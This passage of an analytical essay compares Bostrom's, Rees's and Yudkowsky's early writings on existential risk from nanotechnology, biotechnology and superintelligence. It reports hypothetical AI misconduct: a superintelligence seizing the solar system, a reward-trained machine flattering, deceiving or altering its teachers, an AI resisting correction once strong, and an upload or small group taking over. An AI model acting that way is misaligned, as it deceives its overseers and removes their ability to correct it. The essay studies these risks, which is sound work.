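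Bostrom's case for nuclear war as an existential risk was weaker than its second place on the list suggests. In 2002 he argued that we could not be sure humanity would survive a nuclear war, that a nuclear winter was possible, and that future arsenals might be larger. By 2006 he was writing that existing stockpiles were probably insufficient to cause extinction even in an all-out war.

Grey goo in the strict sense, meaning an accident, ranked only sixth because engineers have several ways to prevent it. They could avoid self-replication altogether, keep the machines in sealed containers, make them depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. Bostrom doubted that armed forces would always take such care. Nuclear technology can in principle be entirely peaceful, yet the great powers ended up with thousands of missiles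 ready to launch at short notice. A state may even make its own controls unreliable on purpose, because an enemy who can't be sure it will hold back has a reason to give way, and an accident would then be partly the result of that choice.

### The argument for preemptive force

Bostrom drew his most drastic policy conclusion from nanotechnology. He imagined that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, and experts can already predict that dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than a reliable defence. Designs for the replicators may already be on the internet, since engineers can design a machine before they have the tools to make it. Most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too.

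In this situation he was confident that the technology would reach rogue states, then hate groups, and "perhaps eventually lone psychopaths", one of whom would sooner or later use it. He thought the only remedy was to stop assemblers from spreading until reliable defences were in place. He proposed temporary limits on how people could use assemblers, with thorough monitoring, rather than a ban. A coalition of states should first try to persuade countries that refused to join. If that failed, it should threaten force and, if necessary, use the minimum required, and it might compensate the population afterwards. He considered going ahead without regulation an act of aggression, because it would put the rest of the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

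The conclusion is hard to avoid if we accept all of the example's assumptions. But real governments would have to judge from intelligence reports and disputed engineering whether the replicators would work and how far behind the defence was, and a mistake would mean starting a war over a machine that might be impossible. Bostrom's answer was that governments cannot wait for a demonstration, because the demonstration might end everything. This is a good reason not to insist on proof, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough.

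Two of his own premises also count against the policy. Because assemblers would not need large plants or rare materials, a coalition might not know where to strike. And if rivals with nanotechnology already have strong reasons to attack first, a coalition that announces it is ready to use force gives other countries one more reason to work quickly and in secret. He made no similar argument for using force against superintelligence projects, although a country about to switch on a carelessly programmed superintelligence would also endanger everyone else.

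### Three sentences on superintelligence

Bostrom's entry on badly programmed superintelligence is three sentences long and cites a text on "Friendly AI" by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He writes that the creators of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, if its intellectual advantage gave it the power to do so. In his example, we ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question.

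Bostrom described the mistake as promoting a subgoal, which an agent wants only as a means, to a supergoal, which it wants for its own sake. The person who asked the question presumably wanted the answer for some further purpose, such as finishing a thesis, and would have dropped the question to stay alive. A machine whose supergoal is the answer would put nothing above finding it, and more computing power would nearly always improve its chances. The machine would be following an instruction that leaves out almost everything the questioner cared about, and it would need no hatred of people or wish for power to do so.

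Bostrom worried about a machine far cleverer than its makers. The mass media at the time often depicted a war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, but in a footnote Bostrom called the probability that such a war would exterminate us extremely small.

Bostrom's entry on superintelligence does not explain how intelligence would give a machine control over the solar system, or why its makers could not test it first or turn it off. He partly answered the first question elsewhere in the paper, where he supposed that a superhuman mind could rapidly invent new technologies or perfect designs for nanotechnology. The machine might then do its damage with the same tools as the terrorist in the first entry on the list. He listed four ways to prevent grey goo but none to prevent a badly programmed superintelligence. He also gave no reason for ranking superintelligence fourth, so he argued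 less for its place than for nanotechnology's.

### Superintelligence outside the bangs

The fourth-place entry covers only superintelligence disasters that cause extinction. Bostrom also named three specific shrieks and a catch-all, and each of the three can begin with a superintelligence.

The first shriek on Bostrom's list begins when a person's mind is uploaded to a computer. Engineers can then run the mind faster, give it more hardware and streamline its structure. The upload may eventually become intelligent enough to set off Good's intelligence explosion. If this happens suddenly, the upload will have superhuman intelligence while everybody else remains much as they were, and it may prevent anybody else from uploading. The future would then reflect one egoist's preferences and, in the worst case, be "worse than worthless".

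Flawed superintelligence is next, with a single sentence about a badly programmed machine that takes over and carries out its faulty goals. The last of the three is a repressive world government, which could arise without any new technology. Bostrom pointed out, however, that a small group could form one if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. Better programming would not prevent this, because the machine would work exactly as its owners intended and the fault would lie in their values.

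Superintelligence also appears in the other two classes, crunches and whimpers. A footnote to the crunches considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. In the main whimper, uploads and machine intelligences can copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution speeds up and favours whoever is most productive, whether or not they still do anything we would value. Bostrom thought a friendly superintelligence might stop this competition before it destroyed everything else, by acting as what he called a singleton, a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation. Nanotechnology has no entry of its own outside the bangs.

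The fourth place understates how much of the total danger Bostrom connected with superintelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deliberate misuse of nanotechnology carries a risk of 5 per cent, grey goo 1 per cent and extinction by superintelligence 3 per cent. If shrieks that begin with superintelligence add another 5 per cent, the total is 8 per cent for superintelligence and 6 per cent for nanotechnology, although superintelligence is still fourth among the bangs. Bostrom called the shrieks substantially probable but never compared them with the bangs, so the paper doesn't settle which technology he thought more dangerous overall. It can be cited as ranking nanotechnology above AI only for the risk of extinction.

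### Whether the machine counts as a survivor

A bang requires the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. In the fourth entry, superintelligence, the calculating machine kills every human being, but it is extremely intelligent and comes from Earth. If it also counts as life, intelligent life has not gone extinct and the scenario is not a bang.

Bostrom didn't discuss the difference between the extinction of humankind and the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. He ranked the bangs by the probability that they would extinguish Earth-originating intelligent life, but described the fourth, superintelligence, as annihilating humankind. His abstracts are also inconsistent. The 2001 draft refers to threats to the survival of intelligent life or to the potential of human civilisation, while the published version refers to threats that could cause our extinction or destroy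 the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life.

The disaster is existential whether or not the calculating machine counts as a form of posthumanity, because a solar system that only works on one mathematical problem has lost nearly all of its potential, and the second half of the definition covers that loss. But the answer determines whether the disaster is a bang or a shriek. In his footnote on the superintelligence that holds humanity back, Bostrom wrote that it would have to be quite limited, since otherwise it would count as some form of posthumanity and the disaster would be a shriek. The same reasoning, applied to the calculating machine, would move superintelligence almost entirely out of the list of bangs, where it is fourth, and make the shrieks correspondingly more probable.

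A harder case is a superintelligence that kills everybody and then builds a flourishing civilisation of machines. Leslie thought that replacing humans with computers would be a tragedy if the computers were not conscious. If they were conscious and happy, Bostrom's definition might not count the replacement as an existential disaster, since intelligent life would have survived and its potential might be intact. Many readers would find this hard to accept. Bostrom came close to the problem when he asked whether a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, but he called the question profound and left it open.

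His later paper *Existential Risk* rewords the definition to refer to "premature extinction" and the potential for "desirable future development". The word "desirable" makes it clearer that a worthless machine future counts as a disaster, but the definition doesn't specify which machine futures would be worthless. Grey goo raises none of these difficulties, because it would leave no minds behind.

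### Which technology should come first

Bostrom thought people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed the principle of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, he would speed up vaccines, drugs and sensors and delay biological weapons. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. He added that work helping attack and defence equally makes no difference to security unless responsible countries do it and increase their lead.

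He then applied the principle to the two technologies and concluded that superintelligence should come first. We would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and an early superintelligence would reduce other risks. It could advise us on policy, and it would speed up progress in nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate shield. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He therefore thought superintelligence especially worth promoting, even though it was fourth on his list of extinction risks.

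Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the period of vulnerability. Suppose that at the pace of human research the shield would arrive twenty years after the first replicators, with a 2 per cent chance of a fatal release in each of those years. The risk over the period is about 33 per cent. If a superintelligence makes research ten times faster, the period shrinks to two years and the risk to about 4 per cent. This assumes that attackers do not speed up as well. A superintelligence that also worked for them could make each of the two years much more dangerous.

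The argument assumes, though Bostrom did not say so, that an early superintelligence would be safe enough to help. Only one with acceptable goals would give good advice or build a shield, and the calculating machine would do neither. The table shows how much this assumption matters. It gives the chance of surviving both technologies, which is the chance of surviving one multiplied by the chance of surviving the other, using the figures above for nanotechnology and three assumptions about superintelligence.

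| Chance that superintelligence ends in disaster | Chance of surviving both if nanotechnology comes first | Chance of surviving both if superintelligence comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, early or late | 53% | 77% |
| 90%, early or late | 7% | 10% |
| 50% if early, 20% if late | 53% | 48% |

If superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, it should come before nanotechnology, even if it is very dangerous. People who survive it are then vulnerable for a shorter time, and those who do not would have faced the same odds later. But the gain is small if a disaster is likely, only three percentage points in the second row. If early superintelligence is more dangerous than late superintelligence, it can be better for nanotechnology to come first. With these figures, that is the case when the early risk is above about 44 per cent.

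The main question is whether delay would make superintelligence safer. We will have to face the danger at some point, but it may not be equally great whenever we face it. Bostrom attributed the danger to a programming mistake, and people make fewer such mistakes when they have had longer to study the problem. His principle could have led him to recommend speeding up research on how to give machines good goals and slowing down research that only makes them cleverer. He did not recommend this in 2002, and although he named vaccines as a protection against viruses, he named no protective technology against superintelligence.

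Bostrom could fairly have pointed out that delay is dangerous too, because each year without a superintelligence to help is another year of exposure to nuclear war, engineered viruses and unforeseen threats. Waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than the total risk from these other dangers in the meantime. His paper has no estimate of either quantity.

He allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so someone who wanted the first superintelligence to be an enhanced human mind rather than an artificial one would have a reason to want nanotechnology first. An upload would begin with a particular person's memories and values, which avoids having to write down human values for a machine from scratch. But that person might be selfish, and a takeover by a single upload was the first disaster on Bostrom's list of shrieks.

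## Martin Rees, 2003: small groups with powerful tools

Whereas Bostrom sorted disasters by the state in which they would leave humanity, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a professor at Cambridge, began with the people who might cause them. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article published shortly before his book in 2003, Rees expected that drugs and implants might have altered people's minds by mid-century, but that there would still be "disaffected or embittered loners and dissident groups". Even one loner, he wrote, could be too many in an interconnected world. The harm could also be accidental, and the American edition of the book, *Our Final Hour* (2003), pairs "terror" with "error" in its subtitle and in a chapter title.

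In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with the magazine Vision, Rees said that a small fraction of people had always had destructive urges, but that the damage one person could do had been limited. He worried that technology would remove the limit. The risk would then depend heavily on how many people had the means. For illustration, suppose that each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, through malice or carelessness. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 0.1 per cent if a thousand people are able, about 10 per cent if a hundred thousand are, and 63 per cent if a million are. Rees expected the numbers to be of this order. Ridley (2024), in *Wuhan wager*, quotes his prediction that by 2020 there would be "thousands – even millions" of people able to cause a biological disaster.

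The arithmetic assumes that the one-in-a-million figure stays the same as the technology spreads. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave reasons to doubt this in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article he wrote with Rees. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus, and that complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, defections and surveillance. Rees answered that one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world. This is true, but it concerns how bad a success would be, whereas Pinker's point was about how rare successes are.

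### Why biotechnology came first

Bostrom had argued that nanotechnology would be hard to police because it needs neither rare isotopes nor large plants. Rees made much the same argument about biotechnology, which relies on small-scale equipment with many peaceful uses. He told Ian Tucker of the *Observer* (2019) that international inspectors can monitor nuclear facilities, but that rules on biotechnology would be hard to enforce globally, as drug and tax laws have been. The computer scientist Bill Joy had also warned about individuals armed with new technologies in a 2000 essay.

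Biotechnology, by contrast, already existed. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo went to Africa in the 1990s to look for the Ebola virus and failed to find it. King (2003), in *Worst possible scenarios*, a review of the book, concluded that a later group could skip the journey and make the virus at home from materials ordered over the internet. That overstated how easy the work was in 2003, but some laboratories already had the skills. According to The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed Rees most, and engineered viruses were closer to reality than his other dangers. Before the book was published, Times Higher Education reported his warning that within 20 to 25 years ordinary individuals would hold power comparable to that of nuclear-armed states.

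Bostrom had ranked a nanotechnological attack first among his extinction risks and an engineered biological agent fifth. His ranking is compatible with Rees's, because Bostrom asked what was most likely to end intelligent life, while Rees mostly asked what could go badly wrong soon.

The physicist Robert Park reported in *End of the world?*, his 2003 review for Issues in Science and Technology, that Rees thought the odds of grey goo were remote, since nobody was close to building a self-copying nanomachine and perhaps nobody could. Rees still included it because of what he called Pascal's wager, which here means multiplying the odds of a disaster by the number of casualties.

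Rees gave even odds to a biological disaster with a million casualties by 2020, which makes 500,000 expected casualties. Grey goo would have killed all 6.3 billion people alive in 2003, so it would match that figure if its probability were about one in 12,600. By this rough comparison, the biological disaster was the greater worry for anybody who thought grey goo less likely than that. Grey goo matters more if future generations count, as they did for Bostrom, because it would also prevent all of them from being born. If the future could be infinite, as Rees sometimes suggested, every extinction risk has an infinite expected loss however improbable it is, so expected losses can't be used to rank one extinction risk above another.

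Park put the probability of grey goo at zero, because bacteria already copy themselves and their limited diet holds them back. This is a strong objection to a machine that resembles a bacterium, but the machine in the scenario would be, in King's words, "more omnivorous than any bacterium". Bacteria's limits do not prove that nobody could design one. Still, billions of years of evolution have produced nothing of the kind, which is some evidence that designing one is difficult.

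Superintelligent computers received much less attention. Park and The Independent's reviewer each mentioned them in a phrase, and King did not mention them. They also fit Rees's organising idea less well than nanotechnology did. A loner might release replicators just as another might release a virus. Bostrom's calculating machine belongs under "error" because it could begin with a small group's mistake, but it would then pursue its own goals and be dangerous in anyone's hands.

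### What the 50 per cent was about

Rees wrote in the book that "our present civilization on Earth" had at best an even chance of lasting until 2100. When Vision asked whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no. He meant a 50 per cent chance that "civilization will suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war", and he thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out.

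Many people nevertheless repeated the figure as the odds of human extinction. King wrote that "humankind" had no more than a 50-50 chance of surviving another hundred years. The publisher's description at the American bookseller Powell's gives "humanity" the same chance, and the one at the Australian bookseller QBD, for *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, gives it to "our species". The New York Press review, *Smile!*, correctly begins with "our civilization" but applies the estimate to humanity in the next sentence. More recently, Yetman (2026) repeated the mistake in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds*.

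The book's titles encouraged readers to confuse the survival of civilisation with the survival of humanity. Rees recalled in *How soon will robots take over the world?* that he had called the book *Our Final Century?* and that his British publisher deleted the question mark. The American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. Tickell (2003) noted in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* that the British edition had the subtitle "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", but quoted the sentence about civilisation accurately. The catalogue entry for the 2004 edition of *Our Final Century* has two subtitles, "Will Civilisation Survive the Twenty-first Century?" and "Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-first Century?".

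Rees is a little to blame if readers mistake his odds for the probability of an existential catastrophe. Just after giving them, he wrote that technology could jeopardise life's potential, "foreclosing its human and posthuman future", which is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

The misreport matters most when somebody sets the three authors' figures side by side:

| Author | Estimated risk | What would have to happen | Period |
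|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie (in his book) | 30% | Human extinction | Five centuries |
| Bostrom | At least 25% | Extinction, or permanent loss of most of humanity's potential | No limit |
| Rees | At least 50% | A setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war | To 2100 |

Rees gives the highest probability, but for the mildest kind of disaster. A collapse from which people recovered after two hundred years would count towards his 50 per cent but not towards Bostrom's 25 per cent. If, hypothetically, one in ten of the setbacks Rees had in mind led to extinction, his figure would imply a 5 per cent risk of extinction this century.

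It is not clear how he arrived at 50 per cent. Reuters reported in June 2003, according to a summary in Bible Study Tools' *Fear, Apocalypse*, that he thought the odds had risen from 20 per cent a hundred years earlier. The Independent's reviewer called the estimate "pretty much guesswork", because of the nature of the dangers.

### The biological prediction and the bet

In 2002 Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Under the prediction's terms, casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead.

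This second 50 per cent is easy to confuse with the first, but the two estimates concern events of very different scales. In *On the Future* (2018), Rees recalled having rated the chance of a million deaths by 2020 at 50 per cent, a stricter threshold than the million casualties in the bet. If the risk of a million-casualty event had stayed at the level he gave for 2002 to 2020, the chance of at least one by 2100 would be about 97 per cent. But a million casualties is far short of a nuclear war, so he could consistently think such events almost certain and the collapse of civilisation only as likely as not.

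Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, for $400 to go to charity. He argued on the website that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen. An American cult had poisoned food, making 751 people ill but killing none, the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five, and an accidental leak from a Soviet weapons plant had killed 66. Rees replied that past trends can mislead when rare, extreme events dominate the total risk, as they do in finance, where a sudden loss can wipe out years of gains.

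Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men immediately agreed to wait for better evidence. In 2022, according to Ridley, they settled on a test: Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men* that they had borrowed the criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus because their own wording was too vague.

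In December 2024 Ridley went through the list, found that none of the agencies had said anything of the kind, and expected Pinker to win. By then, however, Rees thought the odds had come to favour a laboratory origin, and Pinker told Ridley that he was uncertain but would "go with .6 for the lab leak". Pinker accepted that winning would not resolve the scientific question.

The bet is therefore weak evidence about who was right, and it would have been weak even with a clear outcome. If Pinker had put the probability at 5 per cent, the absence of such an event would have favoured his estimate over Rees's by a factor of only about two, since Rees had also thought it quite possible that nothing would happen. An event that certainly came from a laboratory would have favoured Rees by a factor of ten, but it would have supported only half of his idea. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is a large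 state institution, and a leak from it would be a familiar kind of error. No embittered loner had caused anything on that scale by 2020.

The economist Robin Hanson thought the forecast "crazy huge". He wrote in *On the Future by Rees*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he and many others would gladly have bet against it, and that there was little evidence that small groups were doing more harm than before.

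### The 2008 foreword

Rees wrote the foreword to Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which has a chapter on nanotechnology and another on superintelligence. He named information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology as the innovations that would drive economic advance. He then wrote that new global threats, possibly as grave as nuclear weapons, would come from "bio-, cyber- and environmental-science, as well as from physics". He thus treated biotechnology and information technology as sources of both wealth and danger, but nanotechnology only as a source of wealth, unless he meant to include it under physics. The foreword does not mention grey goo.

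Rees may have been using "nanotechnology" in its newer, broader sense. He had already told Vision that miniaturisation and information technology were benign because they improve people's lives without using more raw materials. That view is consistent with his book including replicators among the dangers, since smaller computer chips have little to do with machines that can consume almost anything.

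The foreword presents the dangers in roughly chronological order. Rees thought the world would surely have to deal with cheap synthetic pathogens, and with the "fanatic or a weirdo" who might make them, within ten to twenty years. Artificial intelligence comes later, in a passage about the end of the century and a post-human era that "may be only centuries away". There he repeated Good's remark about the last invention but left out the condition that the machine be docile, and so omitted the reason for worrying. He advised keeping our minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction. He admitted that he had once thought such speculation irrelevant to practical policy and had changed his mind.

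### His later comparisons

In *On the Future*, Rees still thought biological error and terror possible within ten or fifteen years, and he wrote that the threat from "technically empowered mavericks" was growing. The chapter on humanity's future on Earth has a section on biotechnology and another on cybertechnology, robotics and AI, but none on nanotechnology. He also repeated his 2003 view that we would be lucky to avoid devastating breakdowns, though he did not expect us to wipe ourselves out. He similarly predicted a "bumpy ride" through the century in a Sunday Times interview, reprinted in part by CSER, the Cambridge research centre on existential risk that he co-founded. He was not too concerned about asteroids, whose odds of hitting us are known and very low.

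Rees has since talked more about AI, though he is less worried about superintelligence than many who work on existential risk. The podcast Keen On America contrasted him with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who fears AI itself. Rees's main worries were engineered pathogens and the collapse of networks. In a video for Digital Science's *TL;DR Shorts*, he said the excitement over AI was exaggerated and that people should worry about things going wrong rather than about a takeover.

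Rees was blunter in *Martin Rees*, an interview with Manolis Andriotakis for the Greek newspaper Kathimerini after he had stepped down as Astronomer Royal. He called the idea of a runaway "singularity" pure science fiction, because computers will not necessarily interact with the real world in the way its believers imagine. He saw the greatest immediate danger in our dependence on global networks that AI controls, such as satellite navigation, air traffic control and supply chains, where a fault or sabotage could spread through the whole system. Leslie had made a similar point about computerised information systems in 1996. Rees's concern about these networks weakens his argument about the singularity, because if AI runs the supply chains, it can already affect the physical world, and a far more capable system might not need robots to do a great deal of harm.

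Rees takes seriously the possibility that machines will eventually replace us. In *On the Future* he wrote that the future would seem bleak if the machines were "zombies", without experiences, but asked why we should not welcome their dominance if they were conscious. The subtitle of *Martin Rees*, Faggella's podcast interview, gives Rees's view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Leslie had also thought that whether replacement would be bad depended on consciousness, but he doubted that computers would have it and therefore treated replacement as a danger. Rees told Andriotakis that his own views were still open.

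### Whether he needed a ranking

Hanson's main complaint about *On the Future* was that Rees "whizzes past dozens of topics", stating an opinion on each without detailed arguments. The complaint also applies to his comparison of risks. In his 2008 foreword, Rees recommended multiplying probability by consequences, but he put numbers on only one specific danger, the biological one. Even if everything he wrote about engineered viruses is right, readers can't tell from it how much more they should worry about them than about a superintelligent machine.

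Rees had some good reasons not to produce an ordered list. He told Vision that he was no expert in many of the relevant sciences and had tried to quote people who were. He has also called scientists "rotten forecasters". Nobody knew in 2003 whether assemblers were possible, so where he placed grey goo would have depended almost entirely on a guess about that. Bostrom did order his list, without giving probabilities, and the order depended partly on how he had divided the entries.

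A better defence is that Rees's central idea makes it less necessary to rank the threats. If the underlying problem is that small groups are gaining the power to do global harm, some remedies work whichever tool those groups choose. The Independent's reviewer found two in the book, narrowing the gap between rich and poor and accepting much closer surveillance, and was disappointed not to find more. Both could reduce the danger from a home-made virus or a home-made replicator, so a government could adopt them without deciding which was more likely.

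Neither would do much about a war between states armed with nanotechnology, which Bostrom included in his first entry, or about a superintelligence whose well-meaning makers had given it the wrong goals. Those dangers need their own remedies. A foundation choosing between funding research on vaccines and research on how to give machines good goals would learn from Rees only that the viruses were likely to come first.

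## Global Catastrophic Risks, 2008: AI as accident, nanotechnology as weapon

Bostrom's next survey of the field was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book he edited with Ćirković and published in July 2008, with a foreword by Rees and chapters by specialists. It drops the ordered list he had used before. After a part on background and method, it sorts the dangers by cause into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. AI is chapter 15, among the unintended consequences, between pandemics and physics experiments. Nanotechnology is chapter 21, among the hostile acts, between biotechnology and totalitarianism.

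Global Catastrophic Risks classes AI as a potential accident, which suits a disaster whose makers mean no harm and would stop if they understood what they were building. The remedy is then mostly knowledge. The book classes nanotechnology as a potential weapon because the danger comes from machines that do exactly what their owners want. Better engineering would only make these weapons work better, so the remedy is to keep them away from dangerous people or to build a defence.

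In 2002, Bostrom had listed nanotechnology twice, with attack first and accidental grey goo sixth. In the 2008 arrangement, each technology is linked to only one kind of disaster, accident for AI and hostile act for nanotechnology, so some cases no longer fit. A small group that used a superintelligence to rule everybody else, which Bostrom had counted among his shrieks, would be committing a hostile act with AI. Grey goo, the best-known accident in the subject, now falls under hostile acts.

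Bostrom and Ćirković admitted that the division was "for convenience only" and often fairly arbitrary. They pointed out that an earthquake is a natural event, but its death toll depends on where and how people build. The positions of the two chapters are therefore weak evidence of what the editors believed. The AI chapter has 38 pages and the nanotechnology chapter 23, but the editors warned readers not to judge a risk's seriousness by the length of its chapter.

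In their introduction, the editors wrote that AI "is not an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk" and that it was a more controversial cause for concern than pandemics. They thought, however, that in the long term general AI exceeding the human brain could be seen as one of the main challenges to humanity's future, "arguably, even as the main challenge". They considered the present risk from both superintelligence and nanotechnology virtually zero, because nobody had built either. They wrote that nanotechnology's future risk "could be extremely severe", but did not call it a main challenge to humanity's future.

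This puts AI ahead, mainly because of its potential benefits and with little regard to likelihood. A challenge includes the good that might come of meeting it, and the editors added that a friendly superintelligence could remove many of the other risks, which nanotechnology could not. The editors gave no probability for either technology, but a survey at the Future of Humanity Institute's conference in Oxford that July collected some.

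### Intelligence as hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work on "Friendly AI" Bostrom had cited in 2002, wrote the chapter on AI. A draft of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, existed by 2006, when he was at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California. He thought the greatest danger of AI was that people decide too early that they understand it, and he spent much of the chapter on misunderstandings.

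One mistake is to think of intelligence as whatever separates Einstein from a dull person. Yudkowsky thought the whole human range was a small dot on a scale that runs from amoebas upwards. People who picture a superintelligence as a brilliant professor in a box will conclude that it is no match for a gun, forgetting that intelligence produced the gun.

Yudkowsky defined an intelligence as an optimization process, a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces", and did not mention people in the definition. Almost none of the possible arrangements of a Toyota Corolla's atoms would be a working car, so a designer who finds one has hit a tiny target. Natural selection also hits such targets, though it has no mind.

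The definition helps explain how anyone could predict what a more intelligent being will do. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict the turns, but you know where you will end up. Similarly, a weak chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but can expect to lose. If we know a superintelligence's target, we may be able to predict where it would take the world, even though we can't predict how it would get there.

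The outcome then depends on the AI's goals. Yudkowsky illustrated the mistake of ignoring them with a comic argument that superintelligences could build cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument never establishes that superintelligences would want to. He found the same gap in arguments that a powerful AI will wipe us out, or cure diseases, because it could.

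Yudkowsky argued that an AI could be dangerous because it was indifferent to people. Possible minds vary so widely, he wrote, that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Most of the goals an AI could have would not include keeping people alive, and a powerful enough machine could destroy us while pursuing one of them. As he put it, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

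This shows that an AI picked at random would be dangerous, but engineers choose among designs and test them, and they want a machine that is useful to people. Whether the danger remains depends on how their efforts might fail, and Yudkowsky described two ways.

### Building the wrong thing, or building it wrongly

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "philosophical failure" for giving an AI a goal that would benefit no one even if the AI achieved it. His example was communism, which many early idealists honestly expected to make people happier, richer and less overworked. If one of them had programmed a powerful AI to establish communism, it would have continued after the evidence turned against the idea, because its instructions were to establish communism, not to improve people's lives.

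The mistake is to program in a means as if it were an end. Programmers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth could still build a machine that discovered the truth, provided they gave it sound methods of learning from evidence. A machine with a fixed political programme could not correct its programmers' error in this way. In Bostrom's 2002 example, the makers of a calculating machine made much the same mistake by turning a subgoal into a supergoal.

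In a technical failure, the goal may be fine but the code does something other than what its makers think. Yudkowsky's example was Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to give machines an innate love of humans. The machines would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then make human happiness their reward. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. If so, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

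The design would pass every test while the machine was weak, because a weak machine can only produce smiling faces by pleasing people. Once the machine grew powerful enough to manufacture the faces directly, it would be operating in conditions nobody had tested, and the same goal would lead it to make faces instead of pleasing people.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The network learned to classify the researchers' photographs perfectly, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. He added that the story might be apocryphal, but thought that engineers had to guard against failures of this type in practice.

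Hibbard replied that the comparison did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, in which a system learns from rewards over time. In his model, people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. This is an improvement, since the machine would not depend on one fixed set of photographs, but it works only as long as the agreement is honest. A machine far cleverer than its teachers could flatter them, deceive them or change their brains. Yudkowsky considered the last possibility when he discussed a machine whose goal was to satisfy its programmers.

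Yudkowsky argued that an AI might understand that its makers had wanted happy people and still have no reason to care. He was answering the many people who feel that so clever a machine would know what we had meant. In his account "the code *is* the AI", so the AI does not read its code as a set of orders and send them back if they look wrong.

These arguments fit the editors' category well. Nobody in Yudkowsky's two examples is malicious or unusually stupid, and he stressed that people can cause huge catastrophes without being either. His arguments also explain why he thought ordinary trial and error was inadequate. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the critical failure of an AI might come only after it was strong enough to resist correction.

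### The chain reaction

That argument is much more worrying if the machine quickly goes from weak to powerful. Good had argued that machines able to design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor as a model to argue that slow, steady research could lead to a sudden jump.

Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Its behavior depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. When *k* is below 1, a chain reaction dies out. The physicists added material gradually with no dramatic effect until *k* reached 1.0006, when the radiation began doubling every two minutes. Without the small fraction of neutrons that emerged late, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

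For an AI that improves itself, *k* is the average number of further improvements it finds after making one. If *k* is 0.9994, a first improvement leads to about 1,700 in all before the process stops. If *k* is 1.0006, the number found in each round doubles roughly every 1,200 rounds, without limit. The two machines would look almost identical to their builders. Yudkowsky also warned against judging the speed of such a process by the speed of AI research, since physicists took years to build the reactor but the reactions inside it took a fraction of a second.

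The comparison shows that a threshold is possible, but improvements to a mind might become harder to find, whereas the uranium in a reactor does not become noticeably harder to split during the first few minutes. If *k* starts at 1.0006 and falls by one ten-millionth in each round, the rate of improvement peaks after 6,000 rounds at about six times its starting level, and the chain eventually dies out. In 2008 nobody had data on whether AI would behave like the reactor or like this variant.

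Yudkowsky's other main evidence was human evolution. Our brains are only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and natural selection acted on our ancestors at a fairly steady rate, yet humans went from living in caves to building skyscrapers. This suggests that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects. But people had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a city, so much of the gain must have come from knowledge accumulated over generations. An AI might not need that time, because it could start by reading what humans had already written.

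He thought sudden jumps were likely, but he also argued for planning around them even if they were unlikely. Just as a bridge built for trucks will carry cars, an AI that would stay friendly through a sudden jump should also stay friendly through slow growth. If no jump came, people could switch to a less demanding plan. The drawback is that a designer who expects a jump has to reject methods, such as watching the machine and correcting it, that would work well if it grew slowly. Time spent on the harder problem could also be wasted.

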